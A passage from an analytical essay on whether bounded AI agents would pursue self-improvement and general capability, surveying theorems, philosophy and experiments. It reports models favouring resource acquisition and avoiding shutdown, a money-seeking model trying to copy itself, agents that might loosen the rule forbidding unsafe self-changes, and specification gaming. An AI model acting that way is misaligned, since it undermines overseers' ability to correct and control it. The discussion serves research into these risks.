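- Misaligned values. If the agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, that is 2 out of 100.
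- A wrong model of the world. If the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε, it loses at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).
- Wrong discounting. If the agent uses γ when the correct factor is a larger one, γ*, it loses at most about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k is the number of steps it takes for γᵏ to fall to one half.

An agent with one of these imperfections still optimizes perfectly, but by a slightly wrong standard. It therefore never adopts a policy that is worse by that standard, and its errors don't accumulate from one modification to the next.

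But a loss that stays constant can still be large. Suppose one maintenance routine never harms a server, and another has a 2 percent chance each day of destroying it. A program that estimates the chance at 1 percent for both will rate them equally. If it picks the risky one, with the discount factor γ at 0.99, it gets only about a third of the value it could have had. Setting γ too low can cause an even larger loss. A program with γ at 0.9 ranks making one repair a day for a week and then none above making none for a week and then one a day forever. With the correct γ of 0.99, the first plan is worth about 7 and the second about 93. The program also has no reason to correct its γ, because it would judge the change using its current γ, which makes the resulting choices look worse.

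Tětek and colleagues analyze the worst case, in which nobody can correct the agent. They don't predict that imperfect agents will deteriorate as fast as the bounds allow. If people care only about the discounted total, the loss is never more than ε. The deterioration matters if they care about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable. Tětek and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that could reason about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

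Their results still raise a problem for the argument about bounded agents. A perfect optimizer can safely modify itself but has little to gain from it. An agent that often misses the best action has much more to gain, but its losses might grow if it modifies itself.

### Demanding a proof

An agent could avoid bad changes to itself by requiring a proof that each change is good. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a program, the Gödel machine, in 2003. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, the machine can rewrite any part of its source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future utility. It starts from axioms about its hardware, environment and goal. It compares each rewrite with leaving the code alone and continuing to search for other rewrites, because a small improvement now might rule out a larger one later.

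If the repair program worked this way, it would accept a new diagnostic routine that provably gave the same answers in half the time. It would reject a routine that had only done well in tests, unless its axioms let it derive a proof about expected utility from the results. It would also have to pass up any good change it couldn't prove useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and these may include statements about which rewrites would help.

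In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty, which arises when an agent tries to hand over to a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. Suppose the repair program runs a script only after proving from its axioms that the script won't erase a disk. Suppose it can also build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. To approve the successor without checking every script itself, the program must prove that any script the successor proves safe really is safe. It must therefore prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion about safety.

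Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends this result to individual statements. If the system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can already prove S. The program can therefore trust the successor's proof that a script is safe only if it can prove the script safe itself, so it would have to do all the successor's work in advance.

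The program could trust a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own. If it has an extra axiom that its other axioms are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses only those other axioms. But each successor would have weaker axioms than the one before, so a program that started with a hundred extra axioms of this kind would run out after a hundred handovers.

This is an obstacle to proof, but an agent can have good reason to trust something it can't prove. In the earlier example of a 5 percent improvement over 1,000 periods, the agent could accept up to a 3.8 percent chance of losing its goal. So the obstacle matters most to an agent that insists on certainty across a long series of successors.

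### When an agent outgrows its evidence

An agent might keep its goal through every change it makes to itself and still become worse at learning. Wang and colleagues study this risk in agents that learn to make predictions from examples. Their main theorem depends on capacity, which is how many different patterns a family of models can fit. For yes-or-no predictions, the usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers.

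Suppose the repair program predicts from a machine's temperature whether it will fail this week. At first, the program can only choose a cutoff and predict failure either above or below it. For two machines with different temperatures, it can produce all four combinations of answers. For three, it can't predict that the coolest and the hottest will fail but the middle one won't, so its capacity is 2.

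If the program can use a polynomial of degree d and predict failure wherever the polynomial is positive, the capacity is d + 1. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any ten records, even if failures have nothing to do with temperature, so matching all ten is no evidence that it will predict the eleventh correctly.

Wang and colleagues count a family of models as learnable if, for any desired accuracy, some number of examples is enough to reach it with high probability, whatever source the examples come from. They prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if all the models it could reach, taken together, have bounded capacity. If the bound is K, the error in measuring how well the models perform shrinks roughly in proportion to √(K/m) as the number of examples, m, grows. Without a bound, the agent might reach models that could fit any pattern in its data, however much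 data it had.

Limiting the capacity of each family separately isn't enough. A family that contains only one model has a capacity of 0, but an agent that could move freely among all such families could fit anything.

An agent could lose the guarantee through a series of changes that each seem sensible. The repair program might raise the degree of its polynomial by one whenever that would fit its present records better. A higher degree never makes the best fit worse, so this test alone sets no fixed limit on the degree. The proof that an agent will keep adding capacity assumes that its utility function directly rewards extra capacity. An agent without that reward could also lose the guarantee if nothing limited its changes, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

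Some kinds of self-improvement, such as a faster processor or a new learning rate, leave the guarantee intact because they don't change which models the agent can reach. The repair program would keep the guarantee if it rented a second server to run its present model faster, but might lose it if it used the server to run ever larger models. Moving to a machine with a small, fixed memory can also make a learnable problem unlearnable, as Wang and colleagues prove.

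They propose a safeguard, which they call Two-Gate. The agent accepts a change only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The new model does better by a set margin on validation data, which are examples the agent didn't train on.
- The new family of models stays within a capacity limit that the designers chose in advance, based on the amount of training data.

Suppose the validation data measure the error rate to within 1 percentage point, and the designers want each change to reduce the true error rate by at least 2 points. The agent must measure a drop of at least 4 points before accepting a change, because the old model's measured error might be 1 point too high and the new model's 1 point too low. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30 percent, and the best model within the limit has a rate of 10 percent, it can accept at most ten changes. The designers can set a higher limit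 when there is more training data, so collecting more data may let the agent use more flexible models.

The safeguard works only if the agent can't weaken it. An agent that would gain from a forbidden change would also gain from loosening the rule that forbids it. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, having someone outside the agent enforce it, or applying similar checks to any change to the rule. They don't claim to have solved this problem, which resembles the difficulty of trusting a successor.

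An agent that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn. Large neural networks often predict well even when their capacity is too high for worst-case theory to explain why. The theorem also assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source, whereas an agent that doesn't know its future tasks may have to learn from very different data later. The theorem is therefore a good reason to be careful about repeatedly enlarging a model on the same evidence, but little reason to avoid reading old fault reports.

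### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

Omohundro and Salib both expect a rational agent to avoid changes that would make it abandon its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about means-rationality, and they argue that abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

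A LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* includes the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. She has failed by the standard of her old goal, but she no longer has that goal.

Some philosophers hold a related "wide-scope" view of instrumental rationality. They say that if you intend an end but not the means you think it requires, you can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end or no longer believing that the means is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes the objection that these responses don't seem equally rational. For instance, giving up the belief seems less rational than giving up the end or taking the means.

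The main objection to the timing argument is that abandoning a goal is irrational at the moment of decision. One critic imagines Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, a job that will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the wall won't get painted. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal at that moment and must keep it to achieve it.

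Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure you will lack the means to your goal, but they make an exception when the means is keeping the goal itself, because an agent that abandons its goal never fails at a goal it still has. The critic replies that not taking the necessary means is itself irrational, whether or not the agent later fails.

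The critic seems right about agents that care now about what happens later. A realistic repair program compares 60 repairs with 0.6 and keeps its objective. It would be indifferent only if it disregarded the repairs it would miss after the change. Several commenters concluded that the argument applies only to extremely short-sighted agents, or to agents that judge the future by their future goals, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agents do. Southan rejected both descriptions, and claims only that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent to abandon its goal, not that any agent will.

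Southan also accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons. The timing argument is therefore compatible with Gallow's finding that agents with randomly chosen desires tend to favour preserving them. One commenter thought that people would probably build AIs that cared about their goals the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, partly because nobody had a good plan for building very useful AIs that didn't. Such AIs would resist changes to their goals even if rationality alone didn't require it.

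If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent could rationally make an improvement that it expected to change its goals. This would weaken Salib's case for declining such improvements, but it would also weaken the case for self-improvement. The repair program spends ten days studying because it cares now about the repairs it will make later. If means-rationality allowed it to drop that goal, it could do so and skip the study. An agent that looks far enough ahead to find study worthwhile will usually also see that the study is wasted if it stops caring about repairs.

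## Whether varied tasks produce general agents or sets of specialists

If the repair program keeps its goal and studies for ten days, it could end up with one understanding of the firm's computers that it applies to every fault, or with a separate routine for each kind of fault. In the ten-task example, which used invented numbers, the general method was better only in a middle range of budgets, and only because the tasks had something in common. Several researchers have proved what an agent must contain if it does well on many tasks, and others have trained systems on many tasks at once and compared them with specialists.

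### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that does well on a wide enough set of multi-step goals must contain a world model. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to a machine, opening it and replacing a part, or a choice between several such sequences. Its length is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate δ if it achieves every goal up to length n with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

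From such an agent's choices, one can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose restarting a crashed machine fixes it with probability 0.6, and the repair program has a failure rate of 0.1. If the program can handle goals of length 11, the estimate of that probability is within 0.23 of the true value. The estimate is within 0.073 at length 101 and within 0.023 at length 1,001. Handling longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. A program with a failure rate of 0.9 that handles goals of length 1,001 must contain about as good a model as one with a failure rate of 0.1 that handles goals of length 101.

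The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a restart has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying the disk, then at length 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be almost five times that probability. So the program could do well at its goals and still be badly wrong about how often restarts destroy the disk.

To extract the model, an observer offers the agent a series of either-or goals and watches its first move. Here, the program must restart crashed machines ten times, and it can commit to one of two outcomes: at most r restarts work, or more than r do. When r is 5, the second outcome has a 63 percent chance, so a good program commits to it. When r is 6, the first has a 62 percent chance, so the program switches. From the switch, the observer can infer that a restart works with a probability between about 0.55 and 0.65. The method works even if the program is imperfect, because any program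 with a failure rate below 38 percent has to make the better choice both times. More attempts narrow the range, so longer goals let the observer extract a more accurate model.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. It also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, since otherwise it couldn't keep going back to try again. This rules out permanent damage, such as an erased disk with no backup.

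Agents that look only one step ahead don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to reach a target state with its next action, even an optimal policy gives no information about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. The need for a world model therefore depends on the first premise of the argument about learning agents, that the agent's objective extends beyond the next step.

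An experiment tested agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, and the error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which are seldom competent at everything, although a 20-state environment is tiny.

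Pursuing new goals in a familiar environment also takes less knowledge than adapting to a new environment. Suppose a machine's fan always fails in the same step as its processor overheats. The repair program can plan for any goal in that environment without knowing which causes the other. If the firm installed a different kind of fan, the program would need to know which was the cause.

### What an agent has to remember

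Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Cifuentes, extends their proof to that case, and to agents that sometimes act at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof concern the hidden states. The best agent commits to the more likely outcome with its first action and then moves at random. This works because the goals have no deadline, though the agent may never find out that it has achieved one. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

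Nayebi takes a different route in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, by studying bets on future observations. The repair program might have to bet on whether an error message will return after it restarts a machine and waits an hour. If m is the distance between the true probability and one half, and w is the chance that the agent makes the worse bet, its regret as a share of the best possible result is

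w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

For an event with probability 0.8, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w, so an agent with a regret of 3 percent on such bets makes the worse bet only 4 percent of the time. For an event with probability 0.51, an agent that always made the worse bet would have a regret of only about 4 percent, so a low regret is almost no evidence of how often the agent makes the better bet.

A program needs memory when two histories end in the same observation but the best bets are opposite. Suppose the message returns with probability 0.8 if someone replaced the cable last week, and 0.2 if nobody did. A program that doesn't remember whether the cable was replaced must bet the same way in both cases, so its regret averages at least 37.5 percent. Any program with lower average regret must therefore distinguish the two histories.

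Simple bets don't require the agent to hold a full belief, since they reveal only whether it thinks an event is more likely than not. Nayebi therefore adds bets in which the agent chooses between betting on the event and betting on a lottery with a known chance of winning. If an agent makes no mistakes with ten evenly spaced lotteries, its choices reveal the probability of the event to within about 0.05.

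If the tasks fall into separate blocks, such as printers and servers, an agent with very low regret must keep the distinctions that matter in each block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. It describes the information the agent keeps, and doesn't require separate parts of the agent for printers and servers. The guarantee is weak for rare tasks. If average regret is 1 percent and events are as predictable as those above, the theorem limits how many important distinctions the agent can lose in a block that makes up half the tests, but sets no limit for a block that makes up 1 percent of them.

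Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar theorem about hidden changes in how the world works and test it in a small maze. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In half of the episodes, the controls for up and down are swapped without the agent being told. An agent without memory succeeded 19 percent of the time after 5,000 training episodes, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. An agent that could see its last three steps succeeded 88 percent of the time, and two agents with a learned memory reached 75 and 78 percent.

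Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, their predictions were no better than chance. After it had tried one arm and returned, they were right at least 97 percent of the time for the agents with memory, but still at chance for the agent without it. Learned memory was also hard to train. An agent with learned memory that was told about the controls still reached only 78 percent, so difficulty working out the controls probably did not cause the other two agents' shortfall.

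These results concern what an agent needs to be competent, not what it wants. In each theorem somebody gives the agent a goal or a bet, and a program that sat idle until then could meet every condition. The results support the value claim, because an accurate world model helps with many goals, including ones the agent has never had. They also suggest that training a system to do well on varied long tasks will give it such a model, whether or not the developers intended that. But they give no reason to expect the system to seek a better model.

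The theorems also don't imply that the competent agent is a single general mechanism. They describe an agent only as a rule that turns goals and histories into actions, so a hundred specialized programs behind a good dispatcher would count as one agent.

### No agent is good at everything

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem to rule out general capability. Suppose ten machines differ in temperature, and the repair program learns whether each of nine will fail and must predict whether the tenth will. If all 1,024 patterns of failure are equally likely, the results for the nine machines give no information about the tenth, and every prediction method is right half the time.

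Now suppose that machines fail above some unknown temperature, and that all 11 patterns this allows are equally likely. A program that has to predict the fifth-coolest machine can look at the fourth and sixth. If both failed or both survived, the fifth will do the same. Only two of the 11 patterns leave any doubt, and a guess is right half the time in those, so the program is right 91 percent of the time overall. The same method would be right only half the time across all 1,024 patterns, but the other 1,013 don't occur here.

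The theorems therefore rule out a learner that beats every other on all conceivable tasks, but general capability as defined here requires only a wide range of tasks that share some regularity. Goldblum and colleagues found plenty of regularity in real data. The theorems don't favour specialists either, because a set of specialists and the program that picks between them together form a single prediction method, which also averages 50 percent over all the patterns.

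Narrower limits do affect real agents. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent follows a fixed rule based on the current state and isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 100 percent, some sufficiently long goal will make it fail more often than that. Small losses can multiply. An agent that does 99 percent as well as possible at each of a series of independent steps does 37 percent as well over 100 steps and less than 1 percent as well over 500. An imperfect fixed-rule agent can therefore satisfy the conditions of the original world-model theorem only up to some finite goal length.

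Lu and colleagues conclude that real agents' knowledge of the world is piecemeal, and they offer a way to check it one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a single transition, its estimate of that transition's probability must be close to the true value. With a true probability of 0.6, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of length 100, their bound on the error is about 0.036, half what the earlier formula gives. But their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can test an agent in a known environment but can't be used to find the probabilities of an unknown one.

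An agent can even benefit from modeling only parts of its world. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that agents able to carry out a range of instructions in ordinary language must have partial models, which cover the actions that matter for those instructions. In simulated tabletop robot tasks, planning with partial models required searching fewer options and earned more reward than planning with full models. For a bounded agent, then, being "general" usually means having the parts of a world model that many tasks use.

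### Training one agent on many tasks

DeepMind ran the best-known early experiments. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a set of simulated 3D worlds with computer-generated tasks. Each task combines a game, a world and a set of other players, so a modest number of parts gives a vast number of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added rules about how objects change, which the agent may have to discover by experiment. Its agent, AdA, gets several tries at a task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them, so it can use what it learned. These projects helped persuade researchers that varied training can produce agents that handle unfamiliar tasks, or learn them within a few tries, without further changes to their weights.

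Later experiments compare generalists with specialists more directly. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trained a single agent, ScaleZero, on 26 Atari games and compared it with 26 copies of an earlier system, each trained on one game. ScaleZero had a higher mean score, but very large gains in a few games can raise a mean. Its median was slightly lower, so the specialists were about as good on a typical game. ScaleZero's design also differs from the specialists', so it is hard to say how much of the difference in scores came from training one agent on all the games.

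Language models give stronger evidence that tasks help one another. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained models to do household chores in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. Some models learned only to pick up objects and put them somewhere, while others learned a mixture of cleaning, heating, cooling and cooking. The models trained on the mixture beat the specialists by 19 percent at picking up and placing objects. The mixed chores also involve finding and carrying objects, so they probably gave more varied practice at the same sub-tasks. This is the kind of sharing that tailcalled described.

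Robots also benefit from varied practice. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, started with a robot control model that could already do many tasks, but unreliably. They repeatedly let it practise a set of tasks and updated it, then tested it on tasks it had not practised. It did better on the new tasks when it had practised more tasks, especially if those called for different strategies.

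The learning method also mattered. One method was to imitate the robot's own successful attempts. Another was to train a critic, a network that estimates how well each possible action will turn out, and use it to choose or improve the robot's actions. Korniak and colleagues found that both methods helped with new tasks when practice was varied enough, but the critic helped much more. The same varied tasks can therefore make one learner more general than another.

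None of these experiments tests whether a general agent stays good at learning, which matters a lot for an argument about self-improvement. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Banyan, a grid world built to test this. The agent has to make a particular object by combining and transforming others in the right order, without being told the recipe. The experimenters can vary the map, the objects and the structure of the recipes separately.

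The agents first trained on one set of tasks and then switched to another. The more varied the first set, the less their success rate fell at the switch. In a second environment, where the agent pushes objects, the success rate fell by about 0.95 after training on a single recipe and by about 0.5 after training on 1,000. Agents that trained on 1,000 recipes also kept what they had learned about the first set, while those that trained on one lost most of it.

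The benefit didn't last when the tasks kept changing. Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten sets of tasks in a row, each with up to 65,536 combinations of map and recipe structure. A little variety helped the agents learn the later sets. With a lot of variety, they stopped making progress on new tasks but kept improving at old ones they no longer practised. The same happened with larger networks, different kinds of memory and several algorithms designed for continual learning.

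An agent can therefore become more generally capable while becoming less able to keep improving. According to the argument about bounded agents, an agent would want both, but it may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. If the repair program trained on every fault report it could find, it might become very good at fixing today's faults but slow to learn next year's. It could avoid some of this slowdown by keeping notes in a file instead of retraining, since the problem arises when learning changes the weights.

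### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler set out the best-known case against general agents in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. People want AI to do particular jobs, such as translating a text or designing a part, and a separate service can do each job with limited time and resources. One of these jobs is developing new services, so the collection could take on almost any task, and improve at its tasks, without containing an agent with long-term goals of its own. On this view, AI could improve very quickly without any system seeking its own improvement.

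One objection to the training claim is that general capability is valuable and people will build it, but the result need not be an agent to which the eight premises apply. For example, a translation service whose objective ends with the current text has no use for later capability, so the first premise is false of it, however well it translates.

Dividing work among specialists requires something to decide which one gets each job. Suppose ten specialists each fix 95 percent of the faults in their own field and none outside it, while a general program fixes 90 percent of all faults. If a dispatcher sends 97 percent of faults to the right specialist, the specialists fix 92 percent of all faults, more than the general program. If it sends only 90 percent to the right one, they fix less than 86 percent. The dispatcher may have to know a lot to be accurate enough, because two faults can produce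 the same error message, and a printer that won't print may have a network problem. The theorems about memory apply to the dispatcher too, so some part of the system has to have some general knowledge.

Training has so far produced more unified systems than a set of separate services. Companies now sell language models that translate, write programs and summarize documents with a single set of weights. One reason, shown in the ALFWorld results, is that a specialist trained only on its own task misses what it could have learned from the others. Drexler's main point still holds, because a model with general abilities can work on one limited job at a time, and those abilities don't make its objective longer-term or broader.

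Protein design would be a good test because biologists have mostly relied on specialized models for it. A general-purpose language model might plan new proteins that work in the laboratory, but call on specialized models to produce the sequences and pick the most promising ones.

Both sides could cite such a success as evidence. A system that nobody built for biology would have done a large part of a specialist's work, which would be hard to explain if capabilities could only be built separately. But it would have needed help from specialized models, and the combination would look a lot like Drexler's collection of services with a general model in charge. To find out which part contributed more, one would have to compare the general model alone, the specialized models alone and the two together on the same targets.

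Combining general knowledge with specialized tools may well be the best choice for a bounded agent. If good tools are available, the agent needs to know enough to choose one, use it and judge the result, and learning to do the tool's job itself would take resources it could use elsewhere. For the same reason, renting a tool was better than ten periods of study on a contract of 300 periods. Such an agent would know something about everything but leave the hardest parts to others, so its general capability would be shallower than the argument seems to imply.

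### Why so few species are intelligent

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be valuable over evolutionary time. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, while *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. Mammal species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

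Klotz also looks at mass extinctions. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Researchers who study the survivors don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. Humans are also the only species that has invented ways to wipe itself out, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

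Some of these comparisons are unfair. Klotz compares horseshoe crabs, a whole group of species, with *Homo sapiens*, a single species. Klotz also picks lineages that are famous for having lasted and leaves out the enormous number of unintelligent species that died out. The record includes only one generally intelligent species, and a young one, so it is weak evidence either way, as Klotz partly concedes.

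The best reply uses evidence that Klotz accepts. Bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild, which fits the idea that brains help animals cope with unfamiliar problems. Klotz also agrees with the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kim Sterelny that intelligence is useful where conditions change quickly and competitors are clever, and wasteful where little changes. The argument about bounded agents likewise applies only to agents that don't know which tasks they will face. A horseshoe crab is closer to a program that repairs one model of printer, which no one would expect to become general.

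Much of the burden of a large brain is also specific to animals. An AI system doesn't go through pregnancy, and its owner can copy it in minutes after training. It still needs energy and hardware, so the premise that capability must return more than it takes to acquire remains open, but the figures for mammals are little evidence for or against it.

The evidence about large-brained animals also shows that a trait can help an individual while endangering its species. Klotz is concerned with how long species last, but an agent that wants to repair machines for the next hundred days cares about what it can do in that time. The extinction record is more relevant to agents that want to last indefinitely. The animals that survived the asteroid impact were generalists in what they could eat, and such an agent might likewise be better protected by backups and spare power supplies than by greater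 intelligence.

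## What trained AI systems do

Trained AI systems are a much closer comparison than horseshoe crabs. Most of the relevant ones are language models, which learn by predicting human text and usually get further training. An AI agent combines a language model with a harness, meaning the program, tools and instructions that let the model act over many steps.

Trained AI systems provide direct evidence that training leads agents to seek improvement only when they seek it unprompted, while working on something else. A model may say it would like to improve because someone asked, and an agent may improve itself because someone designed or told it to do so.

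### Asking models what they want

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other language models. Many of the questions presented a statement for the model to agree or disagree with, and some statements were about becoming more intelligent or acquiring computing power. Larger models were more likely to give answers that favored acquiring resources and preserving their goals. Models with more training on human feedback were more likely to give answers that favored avoiding being shut down.

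These models are long out of date, and there were good reasons to doubt their answers even then. Perez and colleagues also found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, so a model might have agreed with a statement because the question seemed to invite agreement. Its training data also included a great deal of fiction and argument about AIs that want power, so it might have been playing the role of one. One could test for role-play by describing the model differently each time, for example as a superintelligence and then as a bookkeeping program. If its answers changed with the description, they would be better evidence about the role than about the model. Asking a model to explain its answer may not help, because models may make up a plausible explanation afterwards, as Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*.

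Another problem is that a model can agree without giving anything up. If the repair program said it would like to fix 75 percent of faults instead of 60, it would at most be endorsing the value claim. To learn whether it would pursue the improvement, researchers would have to see whether it gave up ten days of repairs.

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues gave models goals to pursue. They compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, with models trained on human feedback. They expected the first group to pursue instrumental goals more often, and they reported cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. Copying itself could help a model make money, so this is better evidence of instrumental goals than a model's agreement with a statement. But a scenario with a single goal and few other considerations may also lead a model to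 act out a familiar story. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, still described the empirical evidence on instrumental goals as limited.

### Systems built to improve themselves

There is much more evidence about agents whose designers built them to improve. Liu and van der Schaar compare several that differ in how much they decide for themselves. STaR, from 2022, learns from its own successful reasoning, but its designers fixed what it practises and how. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, picks its own next task and stores each new skill as a short program. It did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum. But Voyager can't assess or change the way it learns.

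The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has it modify itself, and tests the result on programming problems. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would have needed a proof that each change was useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine's success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on one set of problems and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on another. The language model inside it stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and ways of working.

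This supports the premise that an agent can gain more from added capability than it gives up to acquire it, at least when tests are quick and reliable. The researchers built the loop and chose the tests, so this doesn't show that a coding agent would start such a process by itself.

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) examined whether gains of this kind carry over to new tasks. Three self-improving systems practised six games. Between games, a system could revise its notes, instructions or code, but not its language model. The simplest system, ACE, kept a playbook of advice. AHE could also change its tools and harness, and HyperAgents had an improver that rewrote the game-playing agent's code.

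Practice raised scores on new examples of the same game at the same difficulty in 16 of the 18 combinations of system and game. But when the systems replayed examples they had already seen, they did worse than before in 8 of the 18. Gains didn't always extend to harder examples. On one game, AHE's score on the hard examples fell from 1.0 to 0.6.

Practising one game had uneven effects on performance in others. Practising Hero made all three systems better at Sweepmine, but practising Sweepmine made all three worse at Hero. HyperAgents scored slightly higher on Farm after practising Combat (1.19) than after practising Farm itself (1.18). So an agent seeking general capability couldn't rely on practising just any game.

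Most of the changes that the systems kept were specific to one game. The share that applied more widely was 8 percent for AHE, 14 percent for ACE and 37 percent for HyperAgents. This is little evidence against the argument about bounded agents, because each system was practising a single game, and an agent that knows its task has reason to specialize.

Varied practice had a large effect in the game Combat. HyperAgents scored 1.43 on new medium-difficulty examples after practising on randomly generated ones, but 0.77 after practising repeatedly on a fixed example. On hard examples, the scores were 1.31 and 0.51. In another game, Hero, practising on a fixed example led to slightly better results at medium difficulty.

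### When an agent may change its improver

HyperAgents was allowed to edit all of its code, including the improver, and a better improver could make every later round of improvement more effective. None of the 345 changes it kept across the six games altered the improver or the process of improvement. Xu and colleagues infer that it had little tendency to modify its improver spontaneously.

Another version, HyperDSH, explicitly allowed the improver to change itself. In runs with three language models, between 21 and 45 percent of the changes it kept were to the improver. HyperDSH also started from a different harness, so the explicit permission may not explain the whole difference. Still, the contrast suggests that these systems modify their improvers mainly when their designers direct them to.

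It isn't clear that HyperAgents made a mistake by leaving its improver unchanged. On new examples of Combat, HyperDSH scored 1.33 when it could change its improver and 1.21 when it couldn't, so the changes seem to have helped. But HyperAgents scored 1.43 without changing its improver. As in the investment model, a better improver is worth building only if enough rounds of improvement remain. Testing whether HyperAgents took this into account would require varying the number of rounds and telling it how many were left.

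### Agents as AI researchers

Changing a harness is easier than inventing a better way to train language models. The research group Epoch AI tests the harder task with an evaluation called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its main training, with 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their techniques with a recent human one that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

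On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and at equal training times the part that counted achieved only 15 percent. Sol seems to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Newer models that had probably read about the human method in training still didn't match its results, and neither did Fable 5 when given the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as is coming up with them. For an agent considering self-improvement, this would make an improvement take more work and lower its expected benefit.

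Other tests give mixed evidence of how original these models are. Prime Intellect gave several models, including Fable 5 and Sol, an AI research task without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. However, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, Fable came up with innovations that two earlier models failed to produce. The earlier models mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule.

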